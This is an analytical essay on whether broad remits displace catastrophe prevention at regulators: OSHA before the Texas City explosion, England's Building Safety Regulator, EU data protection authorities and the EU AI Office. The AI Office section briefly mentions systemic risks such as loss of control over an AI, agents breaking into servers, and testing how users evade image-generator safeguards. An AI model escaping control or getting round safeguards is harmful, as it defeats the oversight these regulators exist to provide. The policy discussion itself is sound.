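On the morning of 23 March 2005, workers at the Texas City refinery restarted a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed, shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people, all contractors working in or near temporary trailers, and injured another 180.

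The fullest account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates chemical accidents. It blames failures at all levels of BP, including budget cuts at the company's Texas City refinery, which was already in disrepair. It also criticises OSHA for concentrating on workplaces with high injury rates. The rate at Texas City was about a third of the industry average. OSHA relied on injury rates to choose where to inspect, which was much the same error that BP made.

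OSHA's standard injury rate is the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers per year, excluding deaths. It mostly reflects everyday accidents. A company can prevent those with handrails and protective equipment and still leave a broken gauge on a tower unrepaired. Explosions are also so rare that a plant at risk of one can have a low rate.

Suppose a refinery with 1,800 workers has 18 everyday injuries a year and a 1 in 30 annual chance of an explosion that would injure 180 people. The explosion risk adds an average of 6 injuries a year, for an expected total of 24. If the managers halve everyday injuries but neglect the equipment until the annual chance of an explosion reaches 1 in 10, the expected total rises to 9 + 18 = 27. Yet in nine years out of ten, the refinery reports only 9 injuries, half as many as before. An inspectorate that relied on the reported injury rate would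 give the refinery lower priority for inspections even though it had become more dangerous.

After 40 special inspections of chemical plants in 1985 and 1986, OSHA concluded that finding potential catastrophes required a different approach from checking compliance with ordinary safety standards. In 1989 an explosion at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. The following year OSHA reported to the president that such disasters were infrequent but catastrophic, and that it would revise its priorities to take account of them.

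### Process-safety inspections before the explosion

In 1990 Congress told OSHA to write rules to prevent catastrophic chemical releases, and the rules took effect in 1992. OSHA planned to enforce them mainly through inspections by trained specialists, which it expected to take several weeks or even months each. Inspectors would check whether a plant had the required safety programme and whether the programme met the rules, then use interviews, samples of records and their own observations to see whether the plant followed it.

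The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted these inspections from 1995 to March 2005 in petroleum refining and seven branches of the chemical industry, which together had about 2,800 plants. Some states run their own workplace safety agencies in place of the federal one.

| Inspections, 1995 to March 2005 | Planned, all eight industries | Unplanned, all eight industries | Planned, refineries | Unplanned, refineries |
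|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal OSHA | 9 | 77 | 0 | 21 |
| State agencies | 48 | 29 | 6 | 11 |

OSHA's ten regions were each supposed to nominate five plants a year, or about 500 over the decade. Federal inspectors carried out nine planned inspections, none of them at a refinery. The other 77 inspections were reactive, and reactive inspections are usually narrower in scope. Even among the planned inspections, five of the nine took less than a month.

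The Texas City refinery received one planned process-safety inspection, in 1998, under a separate local programme. Every other inspection in the 20 years before the explosion was unplanned. OSHA recorded ten deaths there in that time and collected $77,860 in fines. After the explosion, it found more than 300 wilful violations and fined BP over $21 million.

The Board concluded that the focus on injury rates had "resulted in reduced attention" to preventing disasters, which is close to a finding of displacement. The fall in inspections offers some support. The 40 special inspections of the mid-1980s amount to about 20 a year, compared with less than one planned federal inspection a year after 1995. But the special inspections belonged to a temporary programme and may have been less thorough. The fall would also fit Sparrow's observation that agencies struggle to make special projects part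 of their routine.

However, the order of events doesn't match the claim, because OSHA was already policing ordinary injuries when Congress added the duty to prevent catastrophes. The inspection counts don't show whether money came with that duty. OSHA resembles Biber's Forest Service, which kept favouring its older, more measurable goal. The Board also thinks better injury data in the 1990s probably increased OSHA's emphasis on injury rates. Those data may therefore have made catastrophic risks easier to overlook.

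Some regulators with broad mandates still inspected hazardous plants regularly while also dealing with ordinary workplace injuries. California's workplace safety agency inspected every refinery each year. Nevada's visited every plant covered by the process-safety rules annually and did a fuller inspection every five years. Britain's Health and Safety Executive spent between 80 and 150 days a year inspecting each of the country's nine refineries, with a team that included process-safety and mechanical engineers. These agencies may have had more money for each plant than regulators that inspected less often.

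### Whether more inspectors would have gone to the right places

OSHA was short of specialists. An official in its Houston South office told the Board that the office's team of three or four inspectors was the only fully trained and experienced process-safety team in the country. Michigan's state agency had two process-safety inspectors for 2,800 facilities.

Inspecting only refineries would not have required a large workforce. Contra Costa County in California had five engineers who inspected about 16 hazardous plants a year, or 3.2 per engineer. The Board cites estimates of between 144 and 203 refineries in the United States. At Contra Costa's pace, between 15 and 21 engineers could inspect each refinery every three years. Covering all 2,800 plants in the eight industries that often would take about 290. These figures are rough because refineries are more complicated than most chemical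 plants, but 15 to 21 engineers looks affordable for a national agency even without new money.

OSHA's method of choosing which workplaces to inspect was a more likely obstacle than a shortage of inspectors. Extra general inspectors sent to workplaces with high injury rates would still have passed over the Texas City refinery. Distance clearly did not keep inspectors from visiting, because the nation's most experienced team was about 30 miles away, although it may not have existed in that form for the whole decade.

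Even when a regulator found a hazard, it did not always get it fixed. In 1992 OSHA cited as unsafe a vent system at Texas City similar to the one that later failed. Amoco, then the refinery's owner, argued that the design met industry standards, and OSHA withdrew the citation as part of a settlement. The company never connected that system to a flare, which would have burned off escaping vapour safely. OSHA lacked the persistence, or perhaps the legal confidence, to follow through on what its inspectors had found.

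The Board recommended that OSHA hire or train enough specialists and expand its training courses. It also asked OSHA to identify the plants most likely to have a catastrophe, using indicators of process safety and data that companies already sent to the Environmental Protection Agency, and to inspect those plants comprehensively. It wanted companies to review the safety effects of mergers, staffing changes and budget cuts. Because OSHA needed a better guide than injury rates, the Board asked the American Petroleum Institute and the United Steelworkers union to develop public indicators of process safety.

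### How far to trust the inquiries

Both inquiries began with a failure, so they provide little evidence about regulators that behaved the same way and had better luck. HSBC had only six supervisors, yet it came through the crisis without capital from the British government. So did Barclays, which shared a team with RBS from early 2007. If either had collapsed, an inquiry would have found the same thin staffing and emphasis on Treating Customers Fairly. Likewise, federal OSHA carried out no planned full inspections at any refinery for a decade, so the lack of inspections can't explain why the explosion happened at Texas City and not somewhere else. Weak supervision may have made these disasters more likely, but a few failures aren't enough to estimate by how much.

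Hindsight is also a problem for these inquiries. Varma objected in a blog post, *FSA Review of Northern Rock Supervision*, that it is always possible to criticise supervisors after the event. Langton (2008), in *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*, reported that Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, acknowledged that the supervision of Northern Rock had been unacceptable but said it was "impossible to judge" whether better work would have changed the outcome. Documents that officials wrote before the disasters, such as McCarthy's letter to Blair, the minutes of the FSA's board and OSHA's promise of 1990, are more reliable because they show what the regulators considered important when they did not know what was coming.

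Agencies also have reasons to prefer one explanation of a failure over another. If a regulator says it had too much to do, legislators may share the blame and give it more money. The FSA wrote its own report on RBS, and by the time it appeared the government had decided to separate prudential from conduct supervision. An account in which conduct work distracted the supervisors supported that decision. The chairman who wrote the foreword had arrived only in September 2008, so the mistakes he described were mostly his predecessors'. However, two specialist advisers gave evidence on the report to a parliamentary committee, according to UK Parliament's *Memorandum on FSA's report into failure of RBS published* (2011).

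But self-interest doesn't explain everything in these documents. The RBS report reflects badly on the FSA's senior managers, saying that they chose to keep teams small and give liquidity a low priority. On Northern Rock, criticism of inadequate resources also came from outside the FSA. Central Banking's *Lessons of Northern Rock* reports that, two months before the audit appeared, Parliament's Treasury Committee had found that the FSA did not give the bank enough resources or time.

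The Chemical Safety Board had less reason to protect OSHA, but it depended on OSHA for information. It asked OSHA how many process-safety inspectors it had and what training they had received, but OSHA had not answered when the report came out. The Board therefore had to rely partly on the official in Houston, who may also have wanted more staff.

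## Regulators bound by law to handle every case

The Financial Services Authority and OSHA could largely choose which risks to examine, and they neglected some of the most serious. Other regulators have far less choice. England's Building Safety Regulator must decide nearly every application for building work in a tall block of flats, however small the job, and Europe's data protection authorities must handle every complaint about the use of personal data. Minor cases should be most likely to crowd out serious ones at regulators like these.

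### How England approves work on tall buildings

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people in June 2017. The public inquiry found that construction companies could often choose their regulator, which gave regulators a commercial reason to be lenient. Baroness Taylor, chair of the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, recalled this finding in a debate (Hansard, *The Building Safety Regulator*, 2026). Parliament removed that choice through the Building Safety Act 2022, which made a new regulator inside the Health and Safety Executive responsible instead.

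Since October 2023 the new regulator has controlled building work in "higher-risk" buildings, which are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high and contain at least two homes, a hospital or a care home. A new block has to pass three "gateways". At gateway 1, officials advise the local council on fire safety before it grants planning permission. At gateway 2, the regulator must approve the detailed plans before work can start. At gateway 3, it checks the finished building, and nobody may move in until it issues a certificate.

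Gateway 2 was the biggest change, because it made builders wait for approval before starting work. The law gives the regulator 12 weeks to decide on a new building and 8 weeks for work in an existing one.

A multidisciplinary team assesses each application, typically with a building inspector, a fire safety specialist and often a structural engineer. At first the regulator borrowed most of these people from councils, fire services and private firms. In written evidence of September 2025, the Building Safety Regulator told the Lords committee that a team took an average of five to six weeks to hold its first meeting, which left two or three of the eight weeks for the work itself. Andy Roe, who was about to become the regulator's chair, relayed a colleague's comparison of the arrangement to a football team whose manager doesn't choose the players (House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee,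 *Corrected oral evidence*, 2025).

Gateway 2 also applies to most building work in blocks where people already live. The exceptions are emergency repairs, a list of exempt jobs and work that a registered installer may certify. All other work falls into Category A, which Parliament meant for major work, or Category B. But Category A includes any change to a building's internal layout or fire protection. Someone who replaces a single fire door inside a flat therefore has to submit the same documents as the developer of a new tower, according to the housing ministry's consultation paper *Improving proportionality and building safety outcomes in building control* (MHCLG, 2026).

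There was a case for a remit this broad. The combustible cladding that spread the fire at Grenfell was installed during a refurbishment, so a regulator that ignored work on existing buildings would have missed it.

### Bathrooms and cladding in the same queue

In *The Building Safety Regulator*, published on 11 December 2025, the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee welcomed the closer scrutiny of tall buildings but called the delays unacceptable. The Construction Index reported that bathroom renovations went to the same hard-pressed teams as everything else, while residents waited for dangerous cladding to be removed. Some applicants waited up to a year for a decision. Taylor later told the Lords that the smaller jobs had "tied up in-demand safety professionals".

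By February 2026 the regulator had received 1,944 Category A applications for work other than replacing cladding, about five times the number it expected. It had received fewer applications for new buildings than it forecast.

The Building Safety Regulator (2026) reported that it had 1,505 gateway 2 applications in progress in late June 2026. Of these, 952 were for internal works, including some in hospitals, and 342 were for external remediation, which mainly means replacing dangerous cladding. Another 138 were for new buildings and conversions. The remaining 73 were projects that the regulator inherited when the firms checking them stopped trading.

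These counts overstate the share of staff time spent on small jobs. In the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026, the regulator decided 218 refurbishment cases, 122 remediation cases and 42 cases for new buildings, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026). Refurbishments made up 54 per cent of all decisions. But if a refurbishment took 20 staff hours, a remediation scheme 60 and a new building 150, which are invented figures, refurbishments would take only about 24 per cent of the hours (4,360 of 17,980, excluding 21 decisions on NHS buildings). Without actual hours for each kind of case, nobody outside the regulator can say how much sooner the cladding would have been removed if bathroom refurbishments had been exempt.

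The regulator's other main job may have suffered more. It must assess how the owners of every occupied higher-risk building manage the risks of fire and structural collapse, and it had 13,075 such buildings on its register in August 2025. It planned to call them all in for assessment over five years, starting with the tallest and those with known dangers such as the type of cladding used at Grenfell. That requires about 218 assessments a month. It completed 346 between January 2025, when it issued its first decisions, and the end of August. At that rate of about 43 a month, assessing every building would take 25 years.

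Owners failed 268 of those 346 assessments. Some had not properly assessed the risks to their buildings, and a few had not considered structural failure at all. An assessment therefore often reveals a problem that needs fixing, although a failed assessment doesn't necessarily mean the building is dangerous. The regulator told the committee that trouble assembling teams had delayed these assessments as well as building approvals, so the two evidently competed for some of the same specialists. But the programme was only months old, and new programmes tend to start slowly.

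### Other reasons for the delays

Many applications were poor. The regulator rejected 40 per cent of gateway 2 applications at the first check, often because they lacked basic information that the law requires. Some applicants could not show how their buildings would avoid collapse. Others submitted computer models in which the ventilation pumped smoke into the fire exits. Each request for further information could add several weeks.

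Most invalid or withdrawn applications were for small jobs. Between May and August 2026, Category A and B work accounted for 257 of the 300 such applications, according to FIS (2026), a trade body for the interiors industry. Someone redoing a kitchen may apply only once, whereas a tower developer can hire consultants to prepare its applications. Handling an invalid application presumably takes less time than a full assessment, but the regulator's staff still have to read it and explain what is missing.

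The regulator was partly to blame for the bad applications. The committee found that the regulator had not made clear how applicants should show that a building was safe. The regulator said it could not write proper guidance until the government finished the detailed regulations, which happened about 12 months later than planned.

The regulator also planned badly. It had expected outside specialists to do more than three-quarters of the work on each application, but its own staff ended up doing most of it. Then two private building control companies failed in 2024, leaving it with 50 partly built blocks and no access to years of records.

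The country also had too few inspectors. Roe told the committee that only about 450 inspectors with the top qualification were available for casework, because about 200 others worked in management. At first, only inspectors with that qualification could assess higher-risk buildings. The regulator has since let less qualified inspectors handle works inside existing blocks, which frees the most qualified for new buildings. It thought higher pay would not have helped much, because that would have drawn people away from the councils and fire services the regulator relied on.

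So the regulator would probably have missed its deadlines even without the bathroom applications. A team that takes five or six weeks to assemble would struggle to decide a complicated case in eight. But the shortage of specialists also means that each small job delays other work more, because an inspector who is checking a fire door can't be checking cladding, and the regulator can't easily hire another.

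### How waiting times changed in 2026

In August 2025 the regulator opened an "Innovation Unit" with its own inspectors and engineers. The unit handled only new buildings at first. A year later, the median time to approve a new building had fallen by almost half, as Housing Today (2026) reported. The regulator also started a plan for remediation cases in April 2026.

| Median weeks to approval | Legal limit | August 2025 | April to June 2026 | 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 |
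|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 12 | 43 | 22 | 20 |
| External remediation | 8 | 43 | 35 | 32 |
| Internal works | 8 | not published separately | 28 | 30 |

In November, the regulator's median times still exceeded every legal limit, and cladding still took the longest. These medians can be misleading because they cover only finished cases, so they rise when staff clear very old applications. During the year, the regulator had cut its backlog of 2024 remediation cases from 42 to 5. Remediation applications submitted in 2026 were taking 22 to 26 weeks.

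Dividing the number of open cases by the number decided each week avoids this problem. In June 2026 the regulator had about 48 weeks' worth of both remediation cases (342 ÷ 7.1) and internal works (952 ÷ 19.8). By November, remediation had fallen to about 29 weeks (292 ÷ 10.2), while refurbishment had risen to about 61 (1,116 ÷ 18.2). The regulator had sped up its decisions on cladding while its backlog of small jobs grew. The comparison is rough, because the June figure for internal works includes hospitals and many small applications leave the queue as invalid without a decision, but the change is large.

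The regulator had to decide every case, but it was still free to choose which to decide first. It took a national scandal, a parliamentary inquiry and new managers for it to use that freedom. The Federal Reserve's supervisors made a similar choice after 2008, when they moved their hours towards the largest banks.

The regulator's priorities were not purely about safety either. In *Building control approval application data October 2025* (2025), the Building Safety Regulator said it was putting new buildings first and also focusing on remediation, "as national priorities". The government wanted 1.5 million new homes by 2029. People already live behind dangerous cladding, while an unbuilt tower endangers nobody. Some of the delay to cladding work may therefore have come from the housing target rather than from applications for bathroom work. But checking new towers also matters for safety,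 since a badly designed one could be dangerous for decades.

### The proposal to take small works out

The committee recommended that the government remove smaller works from the regulator's approval process or create a quicker route for them. In March 2026 the government proposed something closer to the quicker route. Most work inside individual flats would move from Category A to Category B, as would small jobs in shared areas, meaning those that three people or fewer could typically finish within five working days. Applicants would send fewer documents but would still need the regulator's approval.

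Ministers gave two reasons for keeping the work with the regulator. Removing the work would have required a new act of Parliament, and some projects might then have needed separate applications to the regulator and the council. The consultation paper also acknowledges that a quick job can have significant effects on a building's safety. Replacing a large proportion of a block's fire doors, for example, could put everybody at risk, although one new fire door inside a flat is unlikely to matter much.

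The ministry estimated that the proposal would save the regulator seven or eight hours per application. In the spring of 2026, the regulator received about 43 applications a week for internal works. If 46 per cent of them were in Category A, as in the period up to February, and each took eight fewer hours, the regulator would save about 8,200 hours a year, or the work of five full-time staff. In the last week of June, 335 people were working on building control applications. Lighter paperwork would help residents, but it would free few specialists to work on cladding. Complete removal would free more, though the ministry published no estimate of how many.

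### A remit that was broad from the start

The regulator is a poor test of the claim that adding minor duties makes serious work worse. Parliament gave it responsibility for small works at the outset, so there was never a narrower regulator to compare it with. It also had to oversee the building control profession, advise ministers on building regulations and keep the safety of all buildings under review. Its resources changed too, because the government paid for more than a hundred new staff. By June 2026, about 152 of the regulator's own people and 493 outsiders had worked on applications.

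A planned change to the regulator's remit may allow a better test. The UK government moved the regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive in 2026 and plans to build a single regulator for the whole construction industry from it, according to the government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026). That would widen its remit on a known date. If the regulator also published the hours its staff spent on cladding before and after that date, researchers could see whether the new duties reduced them.

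### The duty to handle complaints in EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, gives each member state's data protection authority more than twenty tasks. Few cases under the GDPR could be called catastrophic. The serious ones involve companies that misuse millions of people's data, or irreversible leaks of medical records. A typical minor case is a shop that won't stop sending someone advertisements.

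Under Article 77, anyone who thinks an organisation has broken the rules in handling their data may complain to an authority. Article 57(1)(f) requires the authority to handle the complaint, investigate it "to the extent appropriate" and inform the complainant of the outcome within a reasonable period. If the complainant hears nothing for three months, Article 78 lets them go to court. Nobody has a similar right to sue an authority for failing to start an investigation on its own initiative.

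Article 57(4) of the GDPR is the main exception to the duty to handle every case. It allows an authority to charge a fee or refuse to act when a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but the authority has to prove that the request meets that standard.

The phrase "to the extent appropriate" seems to give authorities a good deal of discretion, and three rulings by the EU Court of Justice have settled part of its meaning. The first, C-26/22 (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which kept records of people's discharge from bankruptcy for three years, although the public register deleted them after six months. Two people complained, and the authority in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. When they sued, the authority argued that a complaint was like a petition, so a court could check only whether the authority had dealt with the matter and told them the result. The Court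 ruled that authorities must examine complaints with all due diligence and that national courts may review the substance of their decisions in full.

Case C-768/21 (2024) concerned a savings bank employee who had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission. The bank disciplined her, and the Hesse authority took no further action, although the customer wanted it to fine the bank. The Court held that an authority doesn't have to respond to a breach with a fine or any other corrective power if that isn't necessary, for instance because the organisation has already remedied the breach and made sure it won't recur.

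The third case, C-416/23 (2025), came from Austria, where one man sent the authority 77 complaints in about 20 months. The authority refused to deal with any more, calling them excessive. The Court accepted that Article 57(4) applies to complaints, but held that a large number is not enough to make them excessive, and that the authority must show that the person is acting abusively. The Court also rejected the argument from scarce resources, because member states must give their authorities the means to deal with all the complaints they receive.

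Together, the rulings give authorities little discretion at the start of a case. An authority may decide that a breach deserves no penalty, but only after it has established what happened, which usually takes most of the time spent on the case. American agencies have much more freedom under *Heckler*. Full court review also makes it riskier to answer complaints briefly, which is how the invented regulator could have kept most of its reserve.

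Two regulators with practically the same statutory duty can have quite different amounts of time left for other work, depending on how their courts interpret the duty. Britain kept the EU's wording in its own law after leaving the EU, but in *Delo v Information Commissioner* (2023), the English Court of Appeal held that the British authority need not reach a final view on the merits of every complaint. It may look into a complaint only far enough to form a view and then stop.

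### What the authorities report about their workload

*GDPR in practice* (2024) is the fullest account of how this works. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights produced it after the European Commission asked for help with its review of the law, and based it on 70 interviews with staff at the authorities in all 27 member states. Many interviewees said they had too few staff and a very large number of complaints, some of them trivial. They said the complaints left little time for investigations of their own, or for other tasks such as giving advice and raising public awareness.

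This finding is close to what the claim predicts, and it comes from countries with very different budgets and legal traditions. But it rests on officials' accounts of their experience, not on measurements of how they spent their hours. Officials know better than anyone what they recently set aside, but they are much less reliable on what they would have done with more time, and any agency asked about its resources has a reason to say that it needs more. Officials also judged which complaints were trivial, and a person who can't get a false debt removed from a credit file may disagree with them.

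According to the European Commission's second report on the GDPR (2024), data protection authorities received more than 100,000 complaints a year and had started more than 20,000 investigations on their own initiative since 2018. Over roughly six years, that is about one self-started investigation for every 30 complaints. The ratio can't show whether handling complaints displaces self-started investigations, since one investigation of a large company may take as long as hundreds of complaints, and authorities differ in how they count complaints and investigations.

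Changes over time are slightly more useful for judging whether complaints displace inspections. The French authority, the CNIL, reported that complaints rose by 8 per cent between 2023 and 2024, from 16,433 to 17,772, while inspections fell by 6 per cent, from 340 to 321. Complaints may have taken staff time away from inspections, but the change could also be chance, and some inspections began with a complaint. Penalties also rose, from 42 to 87, mostly because the CNIL used a simplified procedure for straightforward cases more often. Judging whether it did more or less serious work in 2024 would require knowing what the 321 inspections covered.

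Authorities already had to hear claims from individuals under the directive that the GDPR replaced, and most have gained staff since 2018. The published figures also leave out the hours spent on large investigations, which a fair test would need.

### Complaints that began major cases

Defenders of the complaints duty reply that protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, and that a right means little if the authority can ignore the person who holds it. On this view, an authority does not set better priorities by dropping small complaints to pursue large companies, because doing so denies some people the protection the law promised them. This may well be right, but it concerns what regulators owe to individuals and does not address whether the duty harms their work on serious cases.

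Some of the most important cases in European data protection began with complaints. In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish authority about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. When the authority declined to investigate, he went to court, and in 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the agreement that thousands of companies had relied on for such transfers. In 2019 the CNIL, the French data protection authority, fined Google €50 million after complaints from two campaign groups, one of which Schrems had founded.

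If the Irish authority had had full discretion, the first of these cases might have ended with its refusal. The duty to act checked the regulator's judgement of what was serious. However, neither case was an ordinary complaint. Schrems and the campaign groups chose their targets, prepared legal arguments and were ready to go to court, and the cases are famous because they succeeded. The cases are good evidence for giving such people a way to force an authority to act, but weak evidence that the other 100,000 complaints a year are worth the time they take.

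### Whether outsiders choose better cases than the agency

A fairer test would compare all the cases that the regulator chose with all those that outsiders started. *Officious Intermeddlers or Citizen Experts?* (Biber and Brosi, 2010) makes this comparison for the US Endangered Species Act. Anyone may petition the government to protect a species under the Act. The Fish and Wildlife Service, which handles most petitions, has to respond by fixed deadlines, and people can sue if it doesn't. Critics had long complained that petitions and lawsuits took over the agency's agenda and drew it away from the species most in need.

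Biber and Brosi compared species that the agency had protected after a petition or lawsuit with species that it had picked itself. The species protected after a petition or lawsuit were at least as threatened as the others, contrary to what the critics' argument implied. They were also more likely to conflict with development, and an agency that wants to avoid trouble has a reason not to protect such species.

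This is the best evidence against the idea that a duty to respond fills a regulator's time with trivia. It also suggests a benefit the multitask model leaves out. Outsiders may force an agency to take up serious cases it has been avoiding, as the Forest Service had avoided the spotted owl.

The finding is limited evidence about complaints. It covers only species that won protection, so it leaves out the staff time spent on failed petitions. Petitions must also contain scientific evidence, and many come from conservation groups with their own biologists and lawyers, so weak cases tend to drop out before they reach the agency. Complaints about a shop's mailing list and applications to move a bathroom wall go through no such filter. Biber and Brosi also measured the quality of the cases, not the time they took from other work. An agency could receive excellent petitions and still have no staff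 left to look for species that nobody had noticed.

Petitioners must also be able to foresee the harm. Biologists can count a declining bird species, and Schrems could find out that Facebook was sending data abroad. Residents of a tall block may know that its cladding is dangerous because surveyors have told them. They are much less likely to know about a weak joint inside the concrete, and the regulator won't receive an application to repair it until someone finds it.

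## The EU AI Office: a wider remit and a small safety unit

The European Commission's AI Office has much in common with the regulators in the claim. One of its main jobs is to prevent very large harms from the most capable AI models, and in 2026 EU legislators gave it many other AI products to supervise. The Office enforces part of the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages.

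### Powers over general-purpose models

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products, such as chatbots and coding tools. A provider is the company that develops a model or product and puts it on the market. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

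Providers of the most advanced models have additional duties, because these models may pose "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over an AI, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

The duties on all these providers began in August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) describes three powers of increasing severity.

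- Under Article 91, the Office can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and other information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. It may do this if the provider's information is insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, warns of a systemic risk.
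- Under Article 93, it can order a provider to obey the rules or reduce a risk. In the most extreme case it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion.

Before August 2026 the Office depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model for cybersecurity work, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not secured access to Mythos, the model that had started a debate about AI and hacking. More staff would not have solved this problem, because evaluators need access to a model to test it.

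The Office can choose which models to examine and has no duty to evaluate every one. In this part of its work, it is more like the FDA in *Heckler* than a data protection authority with many complaints to handle.

### What the Digital Omnibus added

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a package meant to make EU digital rules cheaper to follow. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The part that concerns the AI Office began to apply on 2 August (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*), the same day the Office gained its powers over models.

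The Omnibus made the Office the only supervisor of two groups of AI systems. (A system is a finished product such as a chatbot, while a model is the software that generates its answers.)

- One group consists of systems based on a general-purpose model where the same company, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both. ChatGPT is an example, because OpenAI also makes the models behind it.
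- The other consists of AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that are one themselves. Here it doesn't matter who developed the underlying model.

The original Act already gave the Office a role in supervising AI systems made by the provider of the underlying model. The Omnibus made that role exclusive, extended it to cases where the model and the system come from different companies in the same corporate group, and added the platforms and search engines.

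The final text, which the Council of the European Union (2026) published, takes several kinds of system out of the first group:

- systems related to products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices;
- systems that help to run critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supplies;
- certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide;
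- systems for the administration of justice.

National authorities supervise these instead, as AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. They also supervise businesses that merely use an AI system, unless the business belongs to the same corporate group as the provider. The Commission had proposed exempting only the products with their own safety laws, so the legislators gave the Office a somewhat narrower remit than the Commission had asked for.

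The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) argued for centralising this work because companies would deal with one regulator instead of many, and because national authorities were struggling to find specialists. The Commission also expected the Office's knowledge of models to help it judge the systems built on them, and vice versa.

This last argument is an example of the complementarity that the multitask model allows. It is fairly convincing for AI agents, which act on a computer network without a person approving each step. To judge whether an agent could break into another company's servers, an evaluator must know both what the AI model can do and which tools the product gives it. The argument is much weaker for a missing label on a synthetic photograph.

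### Which of the new matters are minor

The wider remit covers matters of very different importance, and many of the rules do not apply yet.

| Added work | Rules apply or enforcement begins | A typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Missing notices on chatbots and missing labels on AI-generated content | August 2026 | Usually minor, though a convincing deepfake can do great harm |
| Banned practices, such as harmful manipulation and unfair social scoring | August 2026 | Grave for the people affected |
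| New bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and on AI-made child sexual abuse material | December 2026 | Grave for the people affected |
| "High-risk" uses, such as tools for selecting job applicants | December 2027 | Anything from a fault in the paperwork to serious discrimination |

Only the first row of the table consists mostly of minor cases. A chatbot that doesn't tell its users they are talking to a machine seldom does much damage. The new bans, which Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) dates to 2 December 2026, concern some of the worst things people do with image generators. These uses seriously harm their victims, though they are not catastrophes in the way a pandemic would be. The claim about catastrophic risk therefore describes only part of what the Omnibus did.

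Some of the new work may help with systemic risk. A provider whose image generator could produce the banned material must take "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent it. To check those measures, the Office's staff will have to find out how easily users can get round them. Evaluators use similar methods to test whether a model will help someone make a pathogen.

One exception to the Office's wider remit leaves out some of the most dangerous uses of AI. National authorities will supervise AI systems that control power grids, even when the provider of the underlying model also built the system. A fault in such a system could harm millions of people.

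### How much of the new work is compulsory

The Office has more freedom over its new cases than data protection authorities have over theirs. Under the final text, it "may" open an investigation, on its own initiative or after a complaint, when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. It has set up an online tool for complaints about the systems it supervises, but the Omnibus does not require it to investigate each complaint.

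Requests from national authorities are harder to put off. If a national authority has good reason to suspect a breach, it can ask the Office to assess it. The Office must then take "utmost account" of the request and, within four months, either say that it will use its powers or explain why it will not.

As a hypothetical example, if each of the 27 member states sent four requests a year and each took 60 hours, the Office would spend 6,480 hours a year on them, or the work of about four full-time staff. The Office could manage this, but the requests have a four-month deadline, and work with a measurable deadline tends to get attention first, while evaluating a model for dangerous abilities has no such deadline.

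Legislators also spared the Office's staff almost all the work of assessing certain high-risk systems, which need an outside assessment before they go on sale. The Office is responsible for these assessments, but the Commission must entrust the work to specialised testing bodies, which the provider pays directly. If England's Building Safety Regulator had been able to send its bathroom cases elsewhere at the applicants' expense, its engineers would have had more time for cladding. The Office can also reclaim the full cost of its enforcement work from companies that break the rules.

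### Fifty-three posts for the new work

The Commission estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time equivalent staff. It acknowledged that the Office's staff were already fully occupied with the AI Act, and that there were only enough of them for the existing scope of supervision. It planned to fill 15 of the 53 posts by moving people from other tasks and the other 38 with additional staff.

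The Commission therefore expected some displacement from the start. The 15 people, equal to about a tenth of the office's 145 staff, were to be five contract staff with legal and procedural expertise, five permanent officials, three people to run a "sandbox" where companies can test AI systems under supervision, and two people to manage IT tools. Few of these roles seem to involve testing models for dangerous abilities. Even if all five officials came from the safety unit, it would lose about 13 per cent of its 38 staff.

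The effect would be far larger if the Office hired none of the 38 new staff but still did all the new work. It would then have to move 53 people, or 37 per cent of its staff.

AP reported on 31 July 2026 that the EU was expanding the Office with "an additional 38 people". These are almost certainly the same posts, because the number and purpose match. But a day earlier, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) described the 38 posts as a proposal that still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Neither report shows that anyone had started work, and it remains unclear how many have since. By coincidence, the Office's existing safety team also had 38 members at the time, so the two groups are easy to confuse.

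A footnote to the Commission's budget figures refers to 48 additional staff, which could cause further confusion. The larger number apparently includes the ten contract staff that the Office intended to move from other tasks.

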